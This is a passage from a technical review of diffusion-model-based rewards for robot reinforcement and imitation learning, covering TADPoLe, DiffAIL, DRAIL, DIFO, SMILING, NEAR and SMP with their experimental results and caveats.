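Because a single frame doesn't show speed or direction, Video-TADPoLe uses AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model built on Stable Diffusion, to score windows of $n$ consecutive frames. It adds separate noise to each frame in a window, predicts the noise for all of them together, and computes the two terms for each frame. A frame belongs to $n$ overlapping windows, and its reward is the average over them:

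$$r_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\text{symlog}(w_1 r^{\text{align}}_{t,i}) + \text{symlog}(w_2 r^{\text{rec}}_{t,i})\right],$$

where $r_{t,i}$ is the term for the frame that follows action $t$ when that frame has position $i$ in the window. With a window of four, the model judges the frame as the first, second, third and last frame of a clip. The reward for a movement thus depends partly on the next three frames, so the algorithm has to wait for them before computing it.

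The video version uses noise levels between 500 and 600. Luo and colleagues suggest that a patch hidden by noise in one frame may remain visible in the next. The model can then reconstruct the picture without the prompt, though more noise makes this harder.

They tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames and reported the best for each task. With eight frames, the agents learned a coherent, repeated motion, but their poses fit the text less well. VIPER did better with longer contexts, but its video model had been trained on the same task.

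### Standing and walking

In the 2024 experiments, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog for two million steps, in 300-step episodes. The main alternative was a reward based on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward is the similarity between the frame's vector and the prompt's vector. For walking, they used a version of CLIP trained on video. In another baseline, Text2Reward, a language model wrote the code for a reward function that could use measurements such as speed.

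The table gives each agent's score under the environment's own reward, with the standard deviation over five runs where the paper reports it:

| Task | TADPoLe | CLIP-based reward | Text2Reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 254 ± 9 | 247 ± 17 | 11 | 288 ± 5 |
| Humanoid walking | 146 ± 48 | 26 ± 40 | 3 | 275 ± 9 |
| Dog walking | 60 ± 9 | 15 ± 10 | 63 | 280 ± 3 |

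TADPoLe and CLIP performed about equally well at standing. TADPoLe clearly outperformed CLIP at walking, where the video model's knowledge of motion should help most. But its walking humanoid earned only about half the score of an agent trained on the true reward, and its walking dog about a fifth. The dog also scored slightly below Text2Reward's. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that TADPoLe's dog appeared to take steps, and they consider its movement the most natural.

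The humanoid's walking score is 146 in this comparison but 226 in the ablations, with the same weights. The 146 comes from five runs and the 226 from three. Those three can't be among the five, because the other two would then have to average about 25, and the standard deviation would be at least 99 instead of 48. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is as large as many of the effects in its ablations. The lower score is safer to use because it comes from more runs.

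No true reward exists for poses such as kneeling or doing the splits, so Luo and colleagues asked 25 people whether a video of each trained agent matched its prompt.

| Prompt | TADPoLe | CLIP-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60% | 52% |
| "a person doing splits" | 84% | 64% |
| "a person kneeling" | 64% | 48% |
| "a dog standing" | 84% | 16% |

In direct comparisons, most participants also found TADPoLe's agents more natural than the CLIP-based ones. The share ranged from 62.5% for the lotus position and the splits to 87.5% for the standing dog. With so few participants, a result of 62.5% could easily be due to chance. The study also used only one video per method for each prompt, so it provides little evidence of how reliably either method produces a good pose.

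The reward responded to small changes in wording. When Luo and colleagues added a hand position to the prompt for standing, the agents learned visibly different poses for raised hands and for hands on the hips.

### Robot-arm tasks

In 2024, Luo and colleagues also tested TADPoLe on MetaWorld tasks, adding the environment's success signal to the text-based reward. TADPoLe averaged a 50.6% success rate across ten tasks, compared with 25.0% for the CLIP-based reward. Stable Diffusion evidently provided useful information about a synthetic-looking robot arm without any training on such images.

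However, the success signal did better alone than with TADPoLe's reward added. Across the 12 tasks in the appendix, including two that no method solved, the success signal alone averaged 50.6%, TADPoLe 42.2% and the CLIP-based reward 20.8%. On the ten tasks in the main comparison, the success signal alone averaged 60.7%, about ten points more than TADPoLe. Adding TADPoLe's reward lowered success at closing a window from 93.0% to 30.0% and at opening a drawer from 74.7% to 45.3%.

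Opening a door was an exception. The agent never learned this task from the success signal alone or with the CLIP-based reward, but with TADPoLe it averaged 40.0% success over ten runs. The standard deviation was 49.0 points, the largest possible for this average, so four runs must have opened the door every time and six never did. This suggests that the reward helps, though unreliably, when the agent would otherwise rarely find success. On five harder MetaWorld tasks, *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* found that TADPoLe did worse than the other baselines.

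### Uneven words and random noise

Luo and colleagues mention that users cannot control how much each word of the prompt contributes to the reward. For example, a simulated dog given the prompt "a dog walking" may stand still because the frame already matches the word "dog".

Kong and colleagues' 2023 measurements may explain this. They estimated how much information a word gives about an image once the rest of the caption is known. For abstract words, including verbs and adjectives, the estimate was usually close to zero because the other words already implied most of the same information. If the same holds for agents, "walking" may add little to the reward for "a dog". A possible remedy is to compare the prediction for "a dog walking" with the prediction for "a dog", instead of with no prompt, so that the noun's contribution cancels. Luo and colleagues did not test this and left control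 over individual words to future work.

TADPoLe's reward is random because the method draws new noise at every step, so the same prompt can produce different behavior in different training runs. *Noise Matters* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes the same instability in diffusion classifiers, where a different draw can change the predicted category. Earlier diffusion classifiers average over many draws, up to hundreds per image, but this would take a lot of computation for an agent that needs millions of rewards.

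TADPoLe reduces the randomness in its reward by using the same noise for both predictions, and some of the remaining randomness averages out over an episode. Wang and Chen instead learn the noise from a few labeled images. With two images per category, their method was more accurate on average than a classifier that averaged five random draws. Using this method to reward an agent would require some labeled frames and might make the reward easier to exploit, since the noise would no longer be redrawn at each step.

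### Adapting the model to the robot's domain

AnimateDiff represents people and dogs in ordinary videos much better than it represents a simulated robot arm. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, a 2025 study by a group that includes three of TADPoLe's developers, tests several ways to add information about the robot's domain. It keeps the Video-TADPoLe reward and changes only the model that predicts the noise.

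The most direct approach is to continue training AnimateDiff's motion component on captioned videos from the domain. Subject customization requires fewer resources. It uses 20 still images to train the image component to associate the robot's appearance with a rare word in the prompt, and it leaves the motion component unchanged.

The third approach leaves AnimateDiff entirely unchanged and trains a separate model, less than a tenth of its size, on the domain videos. The two models' noise predictions are then combined. In the version called inverse probabilistic adaptation, the large model leads:

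$$\tilde\epsilon_y = \hat\epsilon + \alpha\left(\hat\epsilon_y + \gamma\, \hat\epsilon^{\,\text{small}}_y - \hat\epsilon\right).$$

The predictions without a superscript come from AnimateDiff, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the text's influence, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the small model. Ordinary probabilistic adaptation swaps the two models' roles.

For walking, the study used 20 demonstrations and five runs per method. For MetaWorld, it used 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks. It then trained agents on nine tasks, seven of which were not in those videos, with three runs each.

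| Model behind the reward | Humanoid walking | Dog walking | MetaWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, unadapted | 146 ± 48 | 60 ± 9 | 39.8% |
| Small domain model alone | 2 ± 0.3 | 76 ± 30 | 30.2% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 112 ± 106 | 45 ± 44 | 31.0% |
| Subject customization | 175 ± 43 | 118 ± 50 | 44.0% |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 2 ± 0.2 | 11 ± 1 | 40.2% |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 93 ± 51 | 89 ± 9 | 68.3% |

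Subject customization gave the best walking scores, nearly doubling the dog's score, even though the images contained no motion. AnimateDiff could apparently already represent walking well enough, but not the simulated body. The still images are also much easier to collect than expert videos, since the robot only has to be visible in them.

On MetaWorld, inverse probabilistic adaptation did best by a wide margin and had some success on all nine tasks. It also raised the result for a second video model, AnimateLCM, from 37.5% to 65.2%. The small model probably supplied knowledge of how the arm moves, while the large one helped interpret prompts for new tasks. For the humanoid, the small model was so poor that combining it with AnimateDiff made the reward worse.

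In the 2024 TADPoLe experiments, agents trained on the success signal alone averaged 67.4% on the same nine tasks, close to the 68.3% reached after adaptation, with the same learning algorithm and number of steps. The 2025 study says it follows the earlier set-up but doesn't state whether its agents also received the success signal. If they did, adaptation may have only removed the harm that the text-based reward had caused. If they didn't, the agents learned about as much from a description and some videos of mostly different tasks as the earlier agents did from direct feedback on success, which would be a much stronger result.

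A model that reproduces the domain's appearance well does not necessarily give a useful reward. The study added heavy noise to videos of tasks that the models had not trained on, had each model restore them, and measured the distance between restored and real videos. The small domain model had the lowest distance, 610, compared with 682 for inverse probabilistic adaptation and 2,643 for unadapted AnimateDiff. Yet agents trained with the small model's reward had the lowest success rate, because the model had learned what the robot's videos look like but not enough about what the prompts mean.

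Direct fine-tuning did poorly in the table but was best at producing new poses and motions from text. In one example, the dog learned to jump using rewards from the fine-tuned model, although the fine-tuning videos showed no jumping. There was no true reward to measure the jump, so it could only be judged from videos of the trained dog.

Adaptation also gives up part of TADPoLe's original advantage, that it needed no recordings from the agent's environment. Even choosing the noise level uses recordings. To avoid training many agents, the study computed rewards for one good and one poor video under various settings and kept settings that scored the good one higher. All the reward experiments used expert videos or still images. The study tested lower-quality demonstrations, in which only 30% of the actions were an expert's, only when the video models generated plans for the robot to follow.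 Inverse probabilistic adaptation still worked well in that test.

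## What changes when the diffusion model also learns from the agent's attempts?

Like VIPER's video model, a frozen diffusion model never trains on the agent's failures, so nothing corrects it when its denoising error is low on frames that no demonstrator would produce. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*, by Huang and colleagues, introduces DIFO, which continues training the diffusion model on the agent's attempts and so makes it a discriminator. Two related methods, DiffAIL and DRAIL, build the discriminator differently.

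### How an agent can exploit a frozen model

The simplest version of DIFO trains a diffusion model only on the demonstrators' transitions, each of which consists of a state $s$ and the next state $s'$. The network receives $s$ intact and $s'$ with noise added, and it predicts the noise. The model is then frozen, and the agent's reward for each of its transitions is minus the model's denoising error. Computing each reward takes one pass through the network. Huang and colleagues also considered generating the expert's next state and rewarding the agent for coming close to it, but generation takes many passes and the suitable distance measure varies by task.

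They warn that a policy can find states that have a low error but look nothing like the expert's. The drawer task suggests two ways this could happen. Some scenes are easy to denoise, such as a bare table after the arm has left the camera's view. The network may also have learned a shortcut. Most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so the network can find much of the noise by subtracting the current frame from the noisy one, and all of it if the arm doesn't move.

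Suppose the reward at each step is the negative of the diffusion model's denoising error, which is 0.05 for an expert's push and 0.02 for a motionless arm. Over 100 steps, pushing earns −5 and waiting earns −2, so the agent waits. Training the model on more videos of good pushes would not necessarily raise the error for waiting. But if the model also trains on the agent's attempts, learning to tell them apart from the demonstrations, frames of the waiting arm soon enter its training data and the reward for waiting falls. GAIL's discriminator is trained this way. The diffusion versions differ in how they convert a denoising error into the probability that a transition came from an expert.

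### DiffAIL: one error and a fixed boundary

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, use a single denoising error $L$ and define

$$D(x) = \exp(-L(x)),$$

where $x$ is a state with the action taken or, for demonstrations without actions, a pair of consecutive states. The error is never negative, so $D$ lies between 0 and 1. As in GAIL, training raises $\log D$ on demonstrations and $\log(1 - D)$ on the agent's attempts. Since $\log D = -L$, the first part is ordinary diffusion training, while the second pushes the error up wherever the agent has been.

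The reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, averaged over the noise levels. In the three-pixel example from the first section, the familiar frame had an error of 0.05, which gives $D = 0.95$ and a reward of 3.02. The frame with a drawer in midair had an error of 1.49, which gives $D = 0.23$ and a reward of 0.26.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in this formula in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*. DiffAIL classifies a sample as expert whenever its error is below ln 2, or about 0.69, but that fixed boundary may not be where the expert and the agent differ. Averaging the error over pixels instead of summing it can also change the classification. In the example, the average over the three pixels would be 0.02 for one frame and 0.50 for the other, so both would count as expert.

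Training can shift the errors to fit the boundary, but this conflicts with denoising well. If the agent matched the experts perfectly, the best possible discriminator would give $D = 0.5$ everywhere, which requires an error of 0.69 on every expert sample. The model would therefore have to get worse at denoising demonstrations as the agent improved. Wang and colleagues note that, in practice, training ends before the discriminator reaches this optimum.

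### DRAIL: two labels and a relative boundary

DRAIL, the method of Lai and colleagues, gives the network a label, "expert" or "agent", and computes the denoising error under each. The two errors, $L_E$ and $L_A$, determine the probability

$$D = \frac{e^{-L_E}}{e^{-L_E} + e^{-L_A}} = \sigma(L_A - L_E), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $L_A - L_E$. The agent gets a higher reward when the expert label makes its behavior easier to denoise than the agent label does.

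Suppose a cluttered scene has an error of 0.9 under the expert label and 1.2 under the agent label. DRAIL gives it $D = 0.57$ and a reward of 0.3. DiffAIL, with a single error of 0.9, would give $D = 0.41$ and classify the scene as the agent's. Clutter that raises both errors equally doesn't change DRAIL's reward, just as an odd-looking robot didn't affect the reconstruction term in TADPoLe. If the agent matches the experts, the two errors only have to be equal, so the model can still denoise well.

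A denoising error approximates a negative log-likelihood, so the difference between DRAIL's two errors resembles FORM's reward, which compares a model of the demonstrators with a model of the agent. However, DRAIL trains its network only to classify, so neither error has to track a likelihood as long as the difference separates demonstrations from the agent's attempts.

### DIFO: transitions without actions

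DRAIL's network takes the expert's actions as input, so it can't learn from demonstration videos. DIFO applies the same idea to transitions. The network denoises the next state given the current one, again under both labels, and

$$D(s, s') = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(L_A(s, s') - L_E(s, s'))\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$, set to 10 in the experiments, controls how sharply the classifier responds to the error difference. A difference of 0.1 gives $D = 0.73$ with $\lambda = 10$, but only 0.52 with $\lambda = 1$.

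DIFO also trains with two losses. A classification loss uses both the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. A denoising loss uses only the demonstrations, under the expert label, and keeps $L_E$ close to a bound on the likelihood.

The formula for the reward has a sign problem. In the published version, Huang and colleagues give the reward as $\log(1 - D)$, which falls as $D$ rises, so an agent that maximized it would learn to behave unlike the expert. They also write that a higher $D$ means a more expert-like transition and should guide the policy, so the formula appears to lack a minus sign. Their code builds on imitation, an open-source library that uses the standard GAIL reward:

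$$r(s, s') = -\log(1 - D(s, s')).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, a transition whose error is 0.1 lower under the expert label earns a reward of 1.31, and one whose error is 0.1 higher earns 0.31.

### Frozen and retrained models compared

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested DIFO on eight simulated tasks, with five runs per task. In six of them, the agent and the diffusion model received positions, velocities and similar measurements. These tasks were moving a point through a maze, moving a four-legged robot through a maze, making a two-legged body walk, and using robot arms or hands to push a block, open a door and open a microwave. The other two tasks, a car-racing game and closing a drawer, used images. On every task, DIFO matched or outperformed the best of the alternatives, which included GAIfO and other adversarial methods.

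The frozen version learned poorly on nearly every task. Its network was larger than DIFO's in most of the settings that Huang and colleagues list, so the poor results probably weren't due to a lack of capacity. This is the most direct evidence that a low denoising error is a poor target for an agent unless the model also learns from the agent's attempts.

The exception was closing the drawer, one of the two image tasks, where the frozen model's reward was good enough even though the model had learned from a single scripted demonstration of 100 transitions. Closing a drawer is easy by the standards of these benchmarks, and even weak baselines learned it in the comparison by Liu and colleagues described earlier. So the evidence against using a frozen model's denoising errors as a reward is strong for joint positions and velocities, but for images it depends on one racing game.

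Huang and colleagues also removed each of the two losses separately on the point maze and the walking task. The agent failed to learn without the classification loss and performed slightly worse without the denoising loss. The failure fits the explanation that the model needs bad examples, but it may exaggerate how much they matter. If the reward formula stayed the same, it still used the error under the agent label, a label the model had never been trained on.

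Another variant kept the labels but denoised the current and next states together, without the denoising loss. It performed about as well as the other adversarial methods and was unstable across tasks, so replacing GAIL's classifier with a diffusion network doesn't account for the whole improvement either. DIFO also seems to benefit from predicting the next state from the current one or from its extra training on demonstrations, but the variant changes both at once, so their effects can't be separated here.

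When Huang and colleagues trained the model to denoise the agent's transitions well under the agent label, as FORM does with its second model, learning became slower and less stable. Success on the door task fell to 0%. They suspect that the agent's behavior changes too quickly early in training for the diffusion model to keep up.

### Learning from fewer demonstrations

The four-legged robot's maze task, AntMaze, also tested how many demonstrations DIFO needs. DIFO succeeded about 80% of the time with 200 demonstrations (14,000 transitions), 70% with 50, and about 20% with 25. The best baseline at 200 demonstrations, an adversarial method based on the Wasserstein distance, fell to 20% with 50, and every baseline was close to zero with 25. All of these agents learned from measurements of the robot's body, so the results don't show how many videos DIFO would need.

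Smoother rewards may explain part of the advantage. Huang and colleagues trained DIFO and GAIfO on an artificial problem with a one-dimensional state, where they could plot the whole reward function. GAIfO's reward dropped abruptly outside the expert data, while DIFO's declined gradually. An agent far from every demonstration can follow a gradual slope back toward the expert, but a flat region of low reward doesn't indicate which way to move. With few demonstrations, the agent spends more time far from any of them.

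The reward is noisy because DIFO computes it from one random draw of noise and one noise level per transition. Over 500 repeated computations, its standard deviation was 32% of the mean early in training and 14% at the end. Averaging over ten draws changed these figures to 25% and 16%. Ten independent draws should have cut the variation by about two-thirds, so the measurements are hard to interpret. Agents learned about equally well however many draws the reward used, at least on the point maze and the walking task.

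### What DiffAIL and DRAIL achieved

Wang and colleagues tested DiffAIL in 2023 on four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using joint states instead of images. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, DiffAIL had the highest score on all four. Its best score on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body runs forward, was 5,362, compared with 4,383 for GAIL and 4,463 for the expert. It also reached about the expert's level when it learned from the expert's states alone, with the same settings.

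An agent that matched the expert exactly would get the expert's score, so an agent that scores higher is doing better at the task but isn't imitating the expert exactly. These results therefore show that the reward led to fast running, but they don't show that the agent reproduced the demonstrated motion.

Wang and colleagues then trained the discriminators with four demonstrations and tested them on 36 others that weren't used in training. DiffAIL recognized between 92.8% and 98.8% of the expert samples, depending on the task, compared with 81.7% to 90.5% for GAIL. This test includes no bad behavior, so a discriminator that labeled everything expert would score 100%. The correlation between an agent's learned reward and its actual score is a more useful measure. It was at least 0.97 on every task for DiffAIL, but ranged from −0.89 to 0.97 for GAIL.

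Lai and colleagues compared DRAIL with both methods on six tasks in 2024, with five runs per task. The first four rows show success rates and the last two show scores:

| Task | GAIL | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 68.6% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Pushing a block | 33.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Turning a block in the hand | 43.8% | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| Four-legged robot reaching a goal | 22.0% | 29.6% | 39.0% |
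| Walking | 3,581 | 4,639 | 5,381 |
| Car racing, from images | 298 | 690 | 746 |

DRAIL did better than DiffAIL on five tasks, though several of the differences are small. Both diffusion methods did much better than GAIL on most tasks. The advantage of DRAIL's relative boundary was clearest when the robot started from more varied positions than the demonstrations covered. When block pushing was tested with twice the noise used in the demonstrations, DRAIL succeeded 99.1% of the time and DiffAIL 40.9%, because some of DiffAIL's runs failed completely.

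These tests may have given the agents a hint about success. In five of the six tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or finishes the track. DRAIL's reward is negative whenever $D$ is below 0.5, so an agent whose behavior still looks unlike the expert's can limit its losses by succeeding, which ends the episode. DIFO's reward is never negative, so an agent would instead lose reward by finishing early. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the episode length in every task except car racing.

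In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) removed the actions from DRAIL's input and used it to teach legged robots to walk to a point and touch it. They compared it with an ordinary discriminator, using the best of five training runs for each. On a real Solo12, a small four-legged robot, the average distance from the target was 5.6 cm with DRAIL and 7.3 cm with the ordinary discriminator. The accuracy was similar given the spread between trials, but the DRAIL robot walked more gently and more like the demonstrations. The discriminator compared joint angles, velocities and the robot's height, not video.

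### SD2AIL: demonstrations from the discriminator

DiffAIL and DRAIL use a diffusion model but don't generate anything with it. In *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the discriminator also generates state-action pairs as extra demonstrations for its own training. SD2AIL keeps the pairs whose $D$ is above the average for the real demonstrations, and each training batch contains seven artificial pairs for every real one. SD2AIL also selects examples more often if the discriminator currently gets them wrong.

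With one real demonstration, SD2AIL outperformed DiffAIL on three of the four MuJoCo tasks and did about as well on the fourth. It outperformed DRAIL and the discriminator-free SMILING on all four. In the walking task, each of the two additions improved on DiffAIL by itself, and combining them worked best.

If the discriminator wrongly gives an odd movement a high $D$, SD2AIL can add similar movements to the expert data, which trains the discriminator to repeat the mistake. The results on the four tasks don't rule this out. Li and colleagues checked the artificial data on Hopper, a task with a one-legged body, by measuring its distance from the real data in the features of a trained agent's network. The distance fell to 85.4, compared with 304.7 for a random policy. But a random policy is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show whether a few of the artificial examples were badly wrong.

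Li and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the exact numbers in this literature. SD2AIL's best score on the walking task was 5,743, which was higher than DiffAIL's in the same experiment but lower than the 6,292 Wang and colleagues had reported for DiffAIL with one demonstration, even though Li and colleagues based their set-up on that earlier work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between DiffAIL's reward and the true score was between 0.77 and 0.92, also lower than in the original study.

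### A reward that changes during training

The same clip can receive different rewards as training goes on, unlike with VIPER's frozen model. An ideal discriminator gives $D = p_E / (p_E + p_A)$, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are how often the experts and the agent show a given behavior. Suppose 60% of experts push the drawer front. While the agent does so only 1% of the time, $D$ is 0.98 and DIFO's reward for a push is 4.11. Once the agent also pushes 60% of the time, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward for the same push is 0.69.

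The lower reward doesn't mean the agent has become worse, but it makes progress harder to monitor, and the agent's estimates of future reward go out of date while it is still learning them. DIFO's discriminator stores up to a million of the agent's past transitions, which should help it keep detecting old exploits as the agent moves on to new ones.

Diffusion discriminators make adversarial training less unstable but don't remove the instability. On a block-picking task, DRAIL succeeded 86.9% of the time with 1.5 times the demonstrations' noise, 49.9% with 1.75 times and 87.2% with twice. Since the success rate was highest on the hardest version, the drop in the middle probably reflects failed training runs rather than a harder task. Stępień and colleagues found DRAIL less stable than the ordinary discriminator on a simulated humanoid. Its best policy was more accurate, but most of its policies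 never learned to switch between walking and reaching.

Evidence on sensitivity to settings is mixed. DRAIL still learned the point maze when Lai and colleagues made its learning rates five times higher or lower, and DIFO also worked with different balances between its two losses. But Huang and colleagues used a classification weight of 0.1 for the point maze and 0.001 for the door task. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and kept a gradient penalty, the stabilizer that improved GAIfO in the FORM experiments.

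The demonstrations also have to be available throughout the agent's training, because every update of the discriminator compares them with new attempts. A developer could share a frozen VIPER model without its training videos, but a DIFO user needs the recordings. The final discriminator may not work as a substitute, because it has learned to distinguish the experts from one particular agent. The demonstrations must also be good, and the expert's states must have the same form as the agent's. Huang and colleagues add that DIFO may combine poorly with rewards from the environment, which would be a serious limitation for tasks where Diffusion Reward depends on a success signal.

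Irrelevant details hurt GAIfO in the FORM experiments, and they are a greater danger with video. Suppose a cable is visible behind the drawer in the agent's attempts but not in the demonstrations. DIFO predicts the next state from the current one, as FORM does, but its classification loss still encourages the network to use the cable to tell the two apart. The network can do this by predicting noise badly under the expert label whenever the cable is visible. Every attempt then gets a low reward, however well the arm moves.

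The two image tasks hardly test this problem. The racing game shows a simple track from above in 64-by-64-pixel grayscale images, and the drawer task uses a fixed camera. The more recent *FM-IRL* (2025) and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) derive rewards from flow matching instead of diffusion, and both use DRAIL as a baseline. Their rewards score states together with actions, so they too need more than a demonstration video.

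## Can diffusion models match behavior without a discriminator?

SMILING, NEAR and SMP all use diffusion-style models instead of a classifier to reward imitation. SMILING trains a second model on the agent's attempts, whereas NEAR and SMP freeze their models before the agent starts to practice. All three build on a quantity called the score.

### The score

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. It points in the direction in which a sample would become more likely, and its size gives the steepness of the rise. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

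$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{\mu - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose experts touch the drawer front at an average height of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The score is −1 at 14 cm, so the gripper should move down. The score is 0.5 at 8 cm, so the gripper should move up. At 10 cm, the score is zero.

A network can learn the score without computing any probability. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the recorded heights, the score of the noisy heights is $-\hat\epsilon / s$, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the best possible prediction of the noise (measured in units of $s$). A diffusion model that predicts noise has therefore learned the score of noisy data. The noise also widens the distribution, so with $s = 2$ the variance rises from 4 to 8 and the score at 14 cm shrinks to −0.5.

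### SMILING: two models trained by regression

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, compare the agent with the experts by comparing their scores. Their measure, the diffusion score divergence, is

$$D_{\mathrm{DS}}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; t,\; s_t} \left\lVert \nabla \log P_t(s_t) - \nabla \log Q_t(s_t) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the agent's states and $Q$ that of the experts'. To estimate it, one draws a state $s$ from the agent, adds noise at a random level $t$ to get $s_t$, and compares the scores of the two noisy distributions, $P_t$ and $Q_t$, at that point. If the divergence is small, the KL divergence between the agent and the experts is small too.

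The expert's score comes from a diffusion model trained on the demonstrations, but the agent's score is unknown. It is tempting to skip it and use the expert model's denoising error on the agent's states. However, that error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\epsilon_E - \epsilon \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\epsilon_E - \hat\epsilon_A \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\epsilon_A - \epsilon \rVert^2.$$

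Here $\hat\epsilon_E$ is the expert model's prediction and $\hat\epsilon_A$ is the best possible prediction for the agent's own states. The first term is the divergence, apart from a weight for each noise level. The second is a variance term, the error that remains because even a perfect model can't fully separate the noise from the variation in the agent's behavior. An agent can lower this term just by varying its behavior less.

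The drawer example, with noise of 2 cm, shows the effect:

| Where the agent touches the drawer | Expert model's error | Agent's variance term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 10 cm, varying as the experts do | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always exactly 10 cm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average 14 cm, varying as the experts do | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The agent that never varies scores better on the expert model's error alone than the agent that matches the experts. A likelihood reward without an entropy term has the same bias. Subtracting the variance term puts the matching agent first.

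SMILING estimates the variance term with a second diffusion model, trained on the agent's states, and gives each state the cost

$$c(s) = \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\left[\lVert \hat\epsilon_E - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_A - \epsilon \rVert^2\right].$$

The algorithm first fits the expert model and freezes it. It then alternates between fitting the agent model to states from all earlier policies and using reinforcement learning to lower the cost. Wu and colleagues prove that inserting an estimate of the agent's score directly into the divergence, the more obvious approach, can cause large errors.

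The cost function has the same form as DRAIL's reward with the sign reversed, but each of SMILING's networks only learns to predict noise in its own data. Training is still formally a game between the policy and the agent model, but the agent model is trained by ordinary regression, which is usually much more stable than training a discriminator. A similar denoising loss on the agent's data hurt DIFO's performance, though DIFO's single network also had to classify.

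### Errors over long episodes

Errors compound in behavioral cloning, so the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the episode's length. Wu and colleagues prove that SMILING's gap grows at most in proportion to the length, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 would multiply the bound for behavioral cloning by 100 and the bound for SMILING by about 10.

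The bound is tighter when the expert's or the agent's performance varies little between episodes. If that variation is negligible and the only other error comes from the expert model, four times as many demonstrations cut the bound to a quarter, whereas earlier bounds for comparable methods would only halve. The theorem assumes that the score models are accurate and that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for each cost. It applies to a policy chosen at random from those produced during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the last one is good.

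In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on six tasks from DeepMind Control and HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The agents had to catch a ball in a cup, make a two-legged body run, and make a humanoid walk, sit, crawl and move between poles. For each task, they used five demonstration episodes of 1,000 states, without actions, and ran each method five times.

SMILING matched the expert and beat every baseline on five of the six tasks, four of them by a large margin. No method reached the expert's level on the sitting task, though SMILING learned fastest there. On the running task, a GAIL-style discriminator learned faster at first but began to oscillate after two million steps, and SMILING overtook it by three million. DiffAIL failed on all four humanoid tasks because its network weights grew without limit.

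### NEAR: from blurred to sharp rewards

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) train a network on demonstrations alone, so it can be frozen and reused, unlike a model that also trains on the agent's states. The network takes two consecutive states and outputs an energy, a single number that equals the log-probability of the noisy data up to a constant. Energy has the opposite sign in physics and most machine learning, but NEAR flips it so that higher is better. Training makes the gradient of the energy point from noisy samples back toward the originals, so the gradient approximates the score. The energy itself is then used as the reward, without any random noise.

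Training with little noise produces a sharp energy function that distinguishes good imitation from nearly good imitation, but the network never trains on movements like those of a policy that has just started learning. A lot of noise makes the function cover a much wider range of movements but blurs fine details.

NEAR therefore learns the energy at several noise levels and starts the agent on the most blurred version. When the agent's average reward rises by a set percentage, NEAR switches to the next sharper version, and if the reward falls by that percentage, it switches back. The energy functions stay frozen, but the agent's reward still changes at each switch.

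Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on a simulated humanoid, using only the learned rewards and five runs per method. The table gives the average distance between the agent's pose and the recorded one, so lower is better:

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
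| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR performed about as well as AMP when it had many clips but clearly worse when it had only one. Diwan and colleagues reason that NEAR has to learn the whole distribution of the expert's motion, while a discriminator only has to tell two sets of motions apart. NEAR's smoothness was closer to the expert's on four of the six motions. When the agents also had to run to a target, NEAR's task return was 1.74, compared with −0.15 for AMP. Results for the mummy-style walk varied far more between runs with NEAR than with AMP, so removing the discriminator did not always make training more reliable.

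Moving from blurred to sharp noise levels made little difference for walking and running, where a single fixed level gave pose errors of 0.49 and 0.62, but it lowered the error for the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94. The agent's reward often dropped when the noise level changed, especially at the sharper levels.

### SMP: a frozen motion model as a reusable reward

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, return to the denoising error, which did poorly as a frozen reward in DIFO. SMP stands for score-matching motion priors, where a prior is a model of how bodies naturally move. A small diffusion model learns from ten-frame windows of recorded motion, described by joint rotations, the positions of hands and feet, and the body's velocity. After each step of practice, SMP adds noise to the agent's last ten frames and computes

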